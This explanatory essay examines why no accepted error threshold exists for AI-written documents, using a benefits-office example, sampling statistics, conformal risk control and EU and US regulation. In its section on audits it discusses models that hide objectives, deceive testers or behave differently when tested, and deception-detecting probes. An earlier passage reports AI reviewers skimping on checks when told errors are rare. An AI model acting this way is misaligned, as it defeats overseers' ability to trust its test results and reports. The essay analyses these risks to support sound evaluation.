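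That result depends on knowing the true error rate. Lijo tested what happens when reviewers are given the wrong rate, using AI reviewers to check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment didn't test people, but a caseworker who has heard that a tool is nearly perfect might well do the same.

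### What the rule leaves out

The cut-off depends on whose losses the office counts. If it counts only the £30 it spends on sending a corrected letter, the cut-off is 4/(0.8 × 30), or about 17%, and the office would send 200 wrong letters a month unchecked. Most of the £500 may be benefit that the claimant never receives. Lijo points out that the person who bears the loss from an uncaught error is often not the one who skipped the check.

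Some losses should not have a price. An office that put a value on a lost appeal might find it cheaper to let a few people lose theirs, even though they had a legal right to be told the correct deadline. Lonkar would instead set a maximum error rate for each critical fact, and forbid automatic processing unless the evidence shows that the tool is below every maximum. As in Verification Coverage, a high average can't make up for a failure, because a tool could get 11 of every letter's 12 statements right and still get every appeal deadline wrong. Lonkar leaves the choice of each maximum to whoever is responsible for the work.

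An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 150 of the month's 200 wrong letters go to the 500 claimants with irregular earnings. Then 30% of their letters are wrong, compared with about 0.5% of everyone else's. If the office applied the rule to each group separately, it would review only those 500 letters. Review would cost £2,000 and the 80 wrong letters remaining across both groups would cost £40,000, for a total of £42,000. That is £18,000 cheaper than reviewing everything, but leaves twice as many wrong letters. Even after review, 6% of the letters to people with irregular earnings would be wrong.

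### How many clean letters it takes

Before it stops reviewing, the office needs evidence that its error rate is below the cut-off. Suppose it picks n letters at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ, because each letter has a 1 − p chance of being right. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%:

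(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, this gives 298.07, so the office needs 299 letters. For 0.025%, it needs 11,982. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the rate, which gives 300 and 12,000. At £4 a letter, the smaller check costs about £1,200 and the larger one about £48,000.

The 95% means that a tool that gets 1% or more of its letters wrong would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a supplier kept submitting new versions that each got 1% of letters wrong, there would be about an even chance that at least one of the first 14 would pass.

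The test also fails many good tools. A tool with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 letters without an error only 22% of the time. One with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. The office could allow one error if it checked 473 letters, but it would have to choose that plan in advance. If it extended the sample only after finding an error in the first 299, a bad tool would have two chances to pass.

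These figures are correct only if the checkers miss nothing and agree on what counts as an error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the office needs 373 letters with no detected errors instead of 299.

### Letters that share a template

The formula also assumes that each letter is a separate piece of evidence. If a template gives the wrong appeal period, every letter based on it will be wrong, and the office learns little more from checking 50 of them than from checking one. Lonkar gives the same warning about invoices that share a supplier's template.

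Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, a multiplier for the sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of letters from each template, and ρ measures how alike those letters are in whether they contain errors. ρ is 0 if errors are unrelated to the template, and 1 if all letters from a template are right or wrong together. With ten letters per template and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the office would need about 1,645 letters instead of 299.

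If ρ were 1, an office would need letters from 299 different templates. An office with only 40 templates would do better to read them all and use its sample to look for errors that vary between letters, such as a wrong payment.

The adjustment is approximate and depends on what the tester is estimating. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes an experiment on documents in which 1,000 related rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for setting a threshold at the median, but about 621 at the 95th percentile. Tests that repeat the same question have a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing such tests, cites work showing that the margin of error can be more than three times the usual estimate. To make up for a threefold difference, a tester would need about nine times as much data.

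A random sample of the whole month's letters can also miss a high error rate in a small group. Among 299 letters picked at random, only about 15 would go to the 500 claimants with irregular earnings. If a tenth of that group's letters were wrong, there would still be about a one in five chance that all 15 were right.

The office could instead test each group separately, but every extra test adds another chance of passing a group whose error rate is too high. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on testing search systems, addresses this by dividing the 5% allowance among the tests. With ten groups, each test gets 0.5%. To show that every group's error rate is below 1%, the office would need 528 error-free letters from each group, or 5,280 in total.

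### When the evidence expires

If the supplier replaces the model, the office has to take a new sample unless it can show that the update made no difference to its letters, for example by running the same cases through both versions.

Proving the 0.025% rate requires checking 11,982 letters, which would take more than a month even if the office checked every letter it sent. A supplier that updates its model every month could therefore void the evidence before the office finishes collecting it. A change in the benefit rules or a new kind of claimant could do the same.

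### Letting the tool decline

The office could set the tool to pass uncertain cases to a caseworker instead of drafting every letter. Researchers call this selective prediction. The tool's coverage is the share of cases it handles, and its selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which here is the share it gets wrong. If it drafts 7,000 of the 10,000 letters and gets 35 of those 7,000 wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 0.5%.

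Neither figure covers the 3,000 letters the system declined, which are probably the hardest. If caseworkers get 4% of those wrong, that adds 120 errors and makes the overall error rate 1.55%. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in companies, therefore evaluates the system together with the people who handle the cases it declines.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that a tool must decline to meet a target. If its error rate is μ and the target is α, the minimum is:

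(μ − α)/(1 − α)

To cut its error rate from 2% to 1%, the benefits office's tool would have to decline at least 102 of its 10,000 letters, even if it declined only letters it had got wrong. That would leave 98 errors among 9,898 letters. A real tool would also decline many correct letters. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, declining more letters would not help, because the rest would still have an error rate of about 2%.

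The benefit of self-checking varies between tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small model that checked its own answers and then declined the least certain 20%. On one set of questions, the error rate among the remaining answers was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% when using a simpler confidence score. On another set, the difference was smaller, 39.5% compared with 44.4%, and a different simple score did better than self-checking.

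### Conformal risk control

The office still needs a cut-off for deciding which letters a person should see. Like Ahuja's method, conformal risk control sets one using cases with known answers, but it also guarantees a limit on the average loss. For the benefits office, it could work like this:

1. Take n letters that caseworkers have already marked right or wrong.
2. For each possible confidence cut-off, count the wrong letters that would have gone out without a flag. Call this number k.
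3. Choose the cut-off that flags the fewest letters while keeping (k + 1)/(n + 1) at or below the target α.
4. Send every new letter below the cut-off to a caseworker.

With 999 marked letters and a 1% target, the chosen cut-off may let through at most nine wrong ones. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next letter being wrong and getting through.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee as:

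E[loss on the next case] ≤ α

For the office, this means that the chance of the next letter being wrong and unflagged is at most 1%. That chance is an average over both the marked letters the office might have happened to use and the new letters it might receive. The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The old and new letters are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A model update between them would break this condition.
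- The loss for each letter is between 0 and 1.
- Flagging more letters never increases the loss.

The last condition holds if the office counts unflagged wrong letters as a share of all letters. It can fail if the office counts them as a share of unflagged letters, because flagging more correct letters would raise that share. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition, the average loss can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount.

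For a 1% target, the method can work with as few as 99 marked letters, compared with 299 for the clean-sample test, because its guarantee is weaker. The limit holds on average over many possible sets of marked letters, so an office with an unlucky set could have a higher error rate. The guarantee also covers only unflagged letters, and a caseworker may still miss errors in the flagged ones.

### A test on medical summaries

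*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on AI summaries in five settings, including radiology reports, hospital records and biomedical articles. An AI judge scored how well the source supported each summary sentence, and low-scoring sentences were flagged. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged hallucination. Over 100 random splits of the documents, the average share of summaries that did was between 5.7% and 12.8% in each setting. Clinicians would have had to review 8% to 24% of the summary sentences.

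Checking for omissions required far more reading. Bedi and colleagues used a related method that aimed for 95% confidence that, on average, no more than 15% of omissions would go unflagged. It met that target in all five settings, but in three of them it flagged 62% to 72% of the sentences in the source. Most of the long documents still had at least one unflagged omission.

This method needs at least 19 labelled documents because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. The same calculation gives 299 letters for a 1% target. Bedi and colleagues also tried stricter targets, down to 5%, but not the 1% that the benefits office wants.

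The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, most of which came from another AI model. When two clinicians labelled a few of the consultation notes, the share of omissions that went unflagged was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The flags seemed to help reviewers. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, either the clinician or the flags identified 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians working without flags, and the reviews took no longer.

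The guarantee can fail badly on unfamiliar data. Kotte set cut-offs for several openly available models using one set of names or factual questions, then applied them to a different set. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. A system that kept retesting its cut-off stayed within the target in those trials, but it needed the right answer to every case, including those it declined, and a benefits office that had all those answers would have little need for the tool.

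A guarantee about the average error rate also doesn't protect the claimants with irregular earnings. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant to control the error rate for each group, but an office using such a method would still need enough marked letters from each group.

### The 25% spot check

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) gives students a much simpler rule. They should check every reference that a general chatbot generates from memory. If a tool such as Elicit extracts facts directly from papers, checking a 25% stratified sample, which includes some items of each kind, such as dates and numbers of patients, is "sufficient verification for most research purposes". Gogovi's reasoning that tools invent less when they work from a document is sensible,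 but it doesn't explain why the sample should be 25%.

Checking a quarter of a batch can be far too little or more than enough, depending on the batch's size. In a batch of 10,000 extractions with 200 errors, checking 2,500 would usually put the error rate between about 1.5% and 2.5%, which is precise enough for most decisions. In a table of 40 extractions, a quarter is only ten, and even if all ten are right, the student can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that nine of the 40 are wrong, which is more than a fifth. An error-free sample from the large batch would leave a similar number of errors possible, about ten, because each error has a three-in-four chance of falling outside the sample, but ten errors would be only 0.1% of that batch.

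A spot check is also a poor way to remove errors. Of the 200 errors in the large batch, about 150 would be outside the sample. If the extractions had the same costs as the benefits letters, each check would cost £4 and prevent an average loss of £8, so it would be worth checking them all. If a check cost more than the loss it prevented, the only reason to check a quarter of them would be to measure the error rate.

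*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much a reader should trust a whole document after a partial check finds nothing wrong. In its main example, the reader starts with a 50% chance that the document is reliable, an unreliable document contains two false claims, and the checker never makes a mistake. To reach 80% confidence, the reader needs a clean check of five claims in a ten-claim document, or 40 claims in an 80-claim document. By the same formula, a clean check of 20 claims out of 80 raises confidence only to 64%.

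A spot check is more useful if finding an error leads to a full check. Suppose a student's table of 40 extractions contains two errors. If she checks ten entries at random, she has a 44% chance of finding at least one error, in which case she would check the other 30 entries and fix both errors. The other 56% of the time, she would see ten correct entries and leave both errors in her review.

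## Why no threshold has been generally accepted

The benefits office can calculate from its own costs that it should review its letters if more than 1% are wrong, but it can't look that limit up. The main European, American and international rules on AI tell organisations to measure accuracy, declare it or manage the risk of errors. None appears to set a maximum error rate for AI-written text.

### The official position in December 2026

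The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a threshold. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act does not specify whether an accuracy of 90% or 99%, for example, would be appropriate.

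Article 15 also covers only some AI-written text. A tool that determines who is eligible for a benefit is high-risk under the Act, but a tool that writes the letter after a caseworker has decided may not be.

The accuracy rule does not apply yet either. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

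The missing standards matter because they could help define "appropriate". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a system meets a harmonised standard that the EU has officially referenced, authorities must presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act unless they can prove otherwise. In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

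CEN and CENELEC have tried to develop standards faster. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well at the public enquiry. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next version. But *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for the part on accuracy. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, the Commission is drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards are late again.

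Even the finished accuracy standard may not contain a limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for a standard under which providers would have to select, declare and reliably measure their own accuracy metrics and levels, taking the risks into account. It also requests metrics suited to particular kinds of system, "where justified", but names no level for any of them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned standard as "not specific to any particular sector", so a limit for benefits letters would not belong in it.

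ISO and IEC are preparing a standard specifically for language systems, ISO/IEC 23282. The draft that DIN (2026) published for comment in September covers many tasks, including summarization and translation, and includes dozens of measures, from word error rates to scores from human listeners. No pass mark appears in its headings. According to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*, its purpose is to define evaluation methods and explain how to select, implement and interpret them.

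In the United States, NIST's risk framework leaves threshold values to human judgement. The latest national commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether those standards will contain numbers. Internal controls concern how a company runs itself, so even strict ones might not limit the errors in a letter that a benefits office drafts with the company's model.

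### Disagreement about how to count errors

An error limit is of little use until people agree how to count errors. When Fox and colleagues changed one instruction to a reviewer, the share of AI-written medical notes found to contain an error rose from 28% to 97%. A hospital could therefore meet or miss any limit between those figures by choosing its reviewer's instructions.

The measures in the ISO/IEC draft would not settle which threshold to accept. Suppose a 300-word letter gives the appeal deadline as 14 March instead of 4 March. Only one word in 300 is wrong, a word error rate of 0.3%, but the claimant who relies on that date misses the deadline and loses her appeal.

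Institutions that need a pass mark have to set their own. At BNP Paribas, a French bank, staff who approve AI models can use a dashboard described in *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026). The dashboard relies on an unofficial interpretation of the AI Act that lists 18 technical requirements, 12 of which existing benchmarks can measure. It sorts the scores into bands with cut-offs at 0.40 and 0.70, which *VERA* describes as policy choices rather than properties of the Act.

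In one review at the bank, a model scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, based on ten responses. If each response was marked either right or wrong, five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% (95% confidence), so the model could belong in any of the three bands.

Some errors are easy to count. A program can check the appeal deadline in a letter, so no reviewer has to decide whether a wrong date is "defensible". Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but this is less of an obstacle to setting a threshold than it seems. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) suggests treating a test as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable when the conditions vary in controlled ways. Two tests of a drafting tool would then need to produce similar error rates, not identical letters. The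 lack of a stable measure is a good reason not to set a limit on "errors" in general, but a poor reason not to set one on wrong deadlines.

### Different losses in different uses

In the benefits office calculations, the cut-off for review fell from 1% to 0.025% when the loss from an uncaught error rose from £500 to £20,000. Either cut-off, applied to both kinds of letter, would be 40 times too strict or too loose for one of them.

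Bisconti and Galisai make the same argument about whole industries. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in a tool that removes harmful posts would be unacceptable in one that helps doctors diagnose disease. They conclude that general standards "cannot define performance thresholds that are meaningful across all sectors" and should instead define families of tests, leaving separate documents called sector profiles to set the limits. A profile for hospital triage might require a tool to find a minimum share of the sick patients and correctly clear a minimum share of the healthy ones. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits.

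Lawyers have a similar problem with the word "appropriate". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for when a company has done enough to reduce a risk, and the tests require stronger controls for worse risks. Tests like these can help a court or regulator reason about a case, but they don't give an office a figure to compare its error rate with.

Differences in loss explain why there is no universal threshold, but not why benefits letters have no threshold of their own. Many public offices send letters with appeal deadlines, and missing a deadline harms claimants in much the same way whichever office sent the letter. The Commission's request permits standards for particular sectors, but somebody would still have to write one for benefits letters.

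### Models that change before the evidence is in

The office's evidence can become invalid when the supplier updates the system or the cases change. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a single evaluation at launch is not enough, but repeating the full evaluation after every change can cost too much. Standards bodies work more slowly than these changes occur. The Commission first requested an accuracy standard more than three years before the starting date DIN gives for the current project.

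When a supplier releases a new model, the earlier evidence that the tool meets the office's limit on wrong deadlines is no longer valid. The limit can stay the same because it depends on how a wrong deadline affects a claimant, which the new model doesn't change.

This problem is more serious when the limit is stricter. A 1% limit requires 299 error-free letters, about 3% of a month's output, so the office could repeat the test after every update. But a 0.025% limit requires 11,982, which is more than the office sends in a month.

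Offices that cannot check enough letters alone could share the work. If 40 offices used the same version of a tool, with the same settings and similar claimants, each could check 300 letters, giving them 12,000 in total. The result would be an average across the 40 offices, so it could mask a high error rate at one of them. The offices would also need a common definition of an error and somebody to collect the results.

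Bisconti and Galisai propose another way to reduce the work. Standards could specify what an organisation can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically, and which changes require formal reassessment. At the benefits office, a program could check the deadline in every letter, caseworkers could read a random sample each month, and a new model would trigger a fresh test. Where nobody knows the right limit yet, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

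### Access without authority

Perhaps nobody has set a threshold because the people who could check a system aren't the ones who can make rules for it. Two papers from 2026 make the best case for this explanation, though neither is mainly about errors in documents.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that observing a system's outputs can support some claims about a model but cannot establish that a hidden property is absent. Such observation includes ordinary tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The table applies their distinction to the benefits office.

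| Type of claim | Example at the benefits office | Can testing outputs support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on bias or on failures under changed conditions | The error rate for claimants with irregular earnings is below 1% | Yes |
| A capability is present | The tool can draft a letter about two benefits at once | Yes |
| No hidden objective | The tool isn't secretly pursuing an aim of its own | No |
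| No deception | The tool never misleads the people who test it | No |

No threshold has been generally accepted because a model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as one that never had such an objective. More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, since both models would pass.

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access to a model each rule seems to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get, and call the difference the "audit gap". They rank access from seeing only outputs, to seeing documents and some of the model's internals, to seeing everything. The assumed and actual access did not match throughout in any of their seven main examples, which include the EU's AI Act. Singapore's AI Verify scheme came closest because tests of outputs can support many of its claims. California's law on the most advanced models, SB-53, had the widest gap because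 it covers catastrophic risks that outsiders can't assess from outputs alone.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings depend partly on judgement. Their full list has 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments, of which they checked only four against the original legal text.

A wrong appeal deadline is visible in the letter, so this argument doesn't prevent anyone from setting a limit on wrong deadlines. The paper says testing is often adequate when people can break a claim into checkable parts and the consequences are moderate. The argument does give the office a reason to sample letters it has already sent. A tool that behaved differently under test might do well on a supplier's trial cases, but it would have no obvious way of distinguishing the letters a caseworker would later check from the rest of that month's letters.

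*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) found a similar gap in a dispute about watermarks. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text. A secret key makes the model slightly favour certain words when several would do, and a detector with the same key counts how often those words appear. Users complained that the mark would lower quality and might identify them. Some said it was easy to remove, while others said it was inescapable. Anthropic denied that it affected quality or carried identifying information.

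Nemecek and colleagues sorted these claims by who could check them:

| Who could settle the claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Claude's text contains no hidden characters | The text itself |
| Outsiders, if the company helps | The watermark doesn't make Claude's writing worse | Matched outputs with and without the watermark |
| Nobody, until new institutions exist | The watermark can't identify a user | An independent audit of the secret keys |

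Anthropic's assurance held up in the one case anyone could check. The last case is the hardest because a company could secretly give each customer a different key. It could then identify a text's source by finding the matching key, without adding anything to the text. An outsider couldn't tell this arrangement from one with a single key.

The researchers could not switch off Claude's watermark, so they tested the published method behind it, Google's SynthID-Text, on two openly available models. They set in advance how much difference they would accept. On 500 prompts for ordinary prose, the watermark changed the text no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. On 364 programming problems, one model showed no loss, while the other's share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. That drop was within the limit of five percentage points, but the margin of error extended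 slightly past it, so the test couldn't rule out a loss above the limit.

An independent team can therefore choose a sensible limit and test against it, but nobody else has to adopt that limit, and the results don't show how Claude behaves. Nemecek and colleagues say that Anthropic could supply matched outputs cheaply, but that no single company can provide an agreed test protocol or an accredited auditor. They also found that guidance on evaluating watermarks from NIST, the US standards institute, is too general to use as a protocol.

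Errors in institutional documents are easier to check because the institution already has most of what a checker needs. The benefits office holds both the letters and the files. The government department above it can presumably demand to see them and set a maximum error rate, but it hasn't done so. One reason may be confusion about whose job it is. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume the other is responsible.

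The explanation works better for comparisons between suppliers. An office can't make a supplier reveal when it changed the model, and it can't run rival tools on other offices' files. A department could arrange both for its own offices, but a small charity buying the same tool couldn't.

### Who gains from vagueness

Suppliers can more easily sell a tool as "highly accurate" if nobody has defined the phrase. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" that favours quick tests over deeper ones, because companies want to release products quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and simple tests are easier to run. Once regulators accept simple tests as evidence, those tests are likely to be copied into later rules.

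The main example is California. SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside safety assessments. SB-53, which became law in 2025, still covers catastrophic risk but drops that requirement and relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. A smaller example is the watermark dispute, in which Google compared watermarked and ordinary text across nearly 20 million live responses but published only overall results, which nobody outside the company could check.

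Institutions that use AI may also prefer to have no threshold. If the benefits office announced a 1% limit, it would be accepting up to 100 wrong letters a month, and a manager might have to defend the limit to someone who had received one of those letters. If the office promised only to "take accuracy seriously", it could make the same number of mistakes without breaking its promise.

But benefiting from vagueness doesn't show that people caused it. Seth and Sankarapu say that the three pressures are uncoordinated and don't claim to have proved that the gradient causes the gap. The Commission gave a more innocent reason for extending its deadline in 2025, that the subject was technically complex and new. Some suppliers would also gain from a clear limit, because it would help customers see that their tools are unusually accurate.

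This explanation can be tested from December 2027, when Article 15 will require providers of many high-risk systems to declare an accuracy level and the metric behind it. If most choose metrics that make their tools impossible to compare, even though better ones are available, it will be harder to believe that providers are being vague for innocent reasons.

### Live captions, aircraft and doctors' notes

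Live television captions show that a regulator can set a numerical limit for errors in language. In 2019 Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, set a minimum accuracy of 98% for live English captions. It uses a version of a scoring method called the NER model:

accuracy = (N − E − R)/N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total deduction for editing errors, such as leaving out part of a sentence, and R is the total for recognition errors, such as writing "fourteen" for "four". The original version of the method deducts a quarter of a point for a minor error, half a point for a standard error and one point for a serious error. Captions of 1,000 words score 98% if they lose 20 points, which could be from 20 serious errors or 80 minor ones.

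Several things made that number possible. Evaluators can compare the captions with a recording of what people said. The method fixes in advance how much each kind of error counts, so evaluators have less to argue about. Anyone can watch the broadcast, and the CRTC has power over broadcasters because it licenses them. The captions also serve one main purpose, so a single limit makes sense.

The benefits office couldn't use the figure, because a 300-word letter whose only error is a wrong appeal deadline would lose one point and score 99.7%, well above the limit. It could still use the method if it gave a wrong deadline enough weight to fail the letter.

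Aviation has a much stricter number but doesn't apply it directly to software. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which usually means about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Partly for this reason, the industry's main software standard, DO-178C, assigns no failure rates to software. Like IEEE's integrity levels, it requires more planning, review and testing for programs whose failure could do more harm.

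Seth and Sankarapu give another reason why aviation and medical devices can have numerical limits. Engineers understand fairly well how these products fail, and physics or chemistry restricts the conditions they operate in. The most advanced AI models have no such boundaries. This argument is fair for a general chatbot, which people can ask anything, but weaker for a tool that copies 12 facts from a claimant's file into a letter.

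Medicine depends much more on licensing and liability than on numerical limits. No general rule sets what share of a doctor's notes may contain an error. She needs a licence to practise, and if a bad note harms a patient, a court may ask whether she took reasonable care. One difficulty with a numerical limit is that doctors can disagree about what a complete note should include.

Medicine uses numerical thresholds when it has a reliable reference. The ISO standard for home blood-glucose meters requires at least 95% of readings to fall within set margins of a laboratory result. A benefits office can likewise check the deadline and weekly payment in a letter against answers it calculates itself. Whether the letter explains a refusal fairly, like the quality of a doctor's note, is harder to check against a reference, and a percentage would add little to a good complaints process.

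### Shared levels or separate limits

Some reformers want common grades of assurance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. They range from time-limited audits to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Shared levels would let a buyer see how thoroughly auditors had examined a company.

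The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, so they can't replace a limit on errors. An audit at the highest level could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a tool gets one deadline in 20 wrong.

Fathom, another American nonprofit, wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Companies whose systems passed would get some protection in lawsuits. Fathom campaigns for laws based on this design, so its claims about the design deserve the same caution as a supplier's claims about a product. The protection would give companies a reason to take part, but it could also make it harder for people to get compensation for a bad letter. If companies could choose their verifier, they might pick a lenient one, unless the government was willing to withdraw lenient verifiers' licences.

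Seth and Sankarapu propose a safeguard against that kind of leniency. In their pilot scheme for checking a model's internals, an independent body sets minimum results before the test begins, and the company and its verifier can agree only to make them stricter. One test requires an AUC of at least 0.95 from a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state to predict, for example, whether a response is deceptive. In a study they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and flagged 1% of honest ones. If ten responses in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that good would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 100 honest ones.

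The same safeguard would suit benefits letters. A department could set a maximum rate of wrong deadlines that no office or supplier could raise by contract. Otherwise a manager with a backlog might accept a worse tool because it was cheaper.

Bisconti and Galisai, by contrast, think that general standards should contain no sector limits. The captioning figure supports this view, since a limit that suits live television would also pass a letter that causes someone to lose her appeal. Their alternative also has drawbacks, because every sector would have to find people who understand both its work and AI testing, and assessors would have to master two sets of standards.

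The two sides are compatible if everyone uses the same method of measurement but each sector sets its own limits. Nemecek and colleagues want a shared protocol for watermark tests because existing benchmarks use different metrics, text lengths and false-alarm rates, so a product could pass one and fail another. A shared protocol for letters would define what counts as a wrong deadline, a wrong payment or an omission, and specify how to sample the letters. Sectors could then choose different limits and still compare their results. This seems the most promising arrangement, though nobody has yet shown that it works for AI-written text.

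Anyone who sets a limit must also expect suppliers to design tools to meet it. If a protocol counted only false statements, a supplier could improve its score by making the letters vaguer. For example, a letter could tell a claimant that her payments will start "soon" to avoid giving a wrong date, or leave out the hardship payment to avoid stating a wrong amount. A limit on false statements would therefore need a matching limit on omissions, which are the hardest errors for both people and AI checkers to detect.
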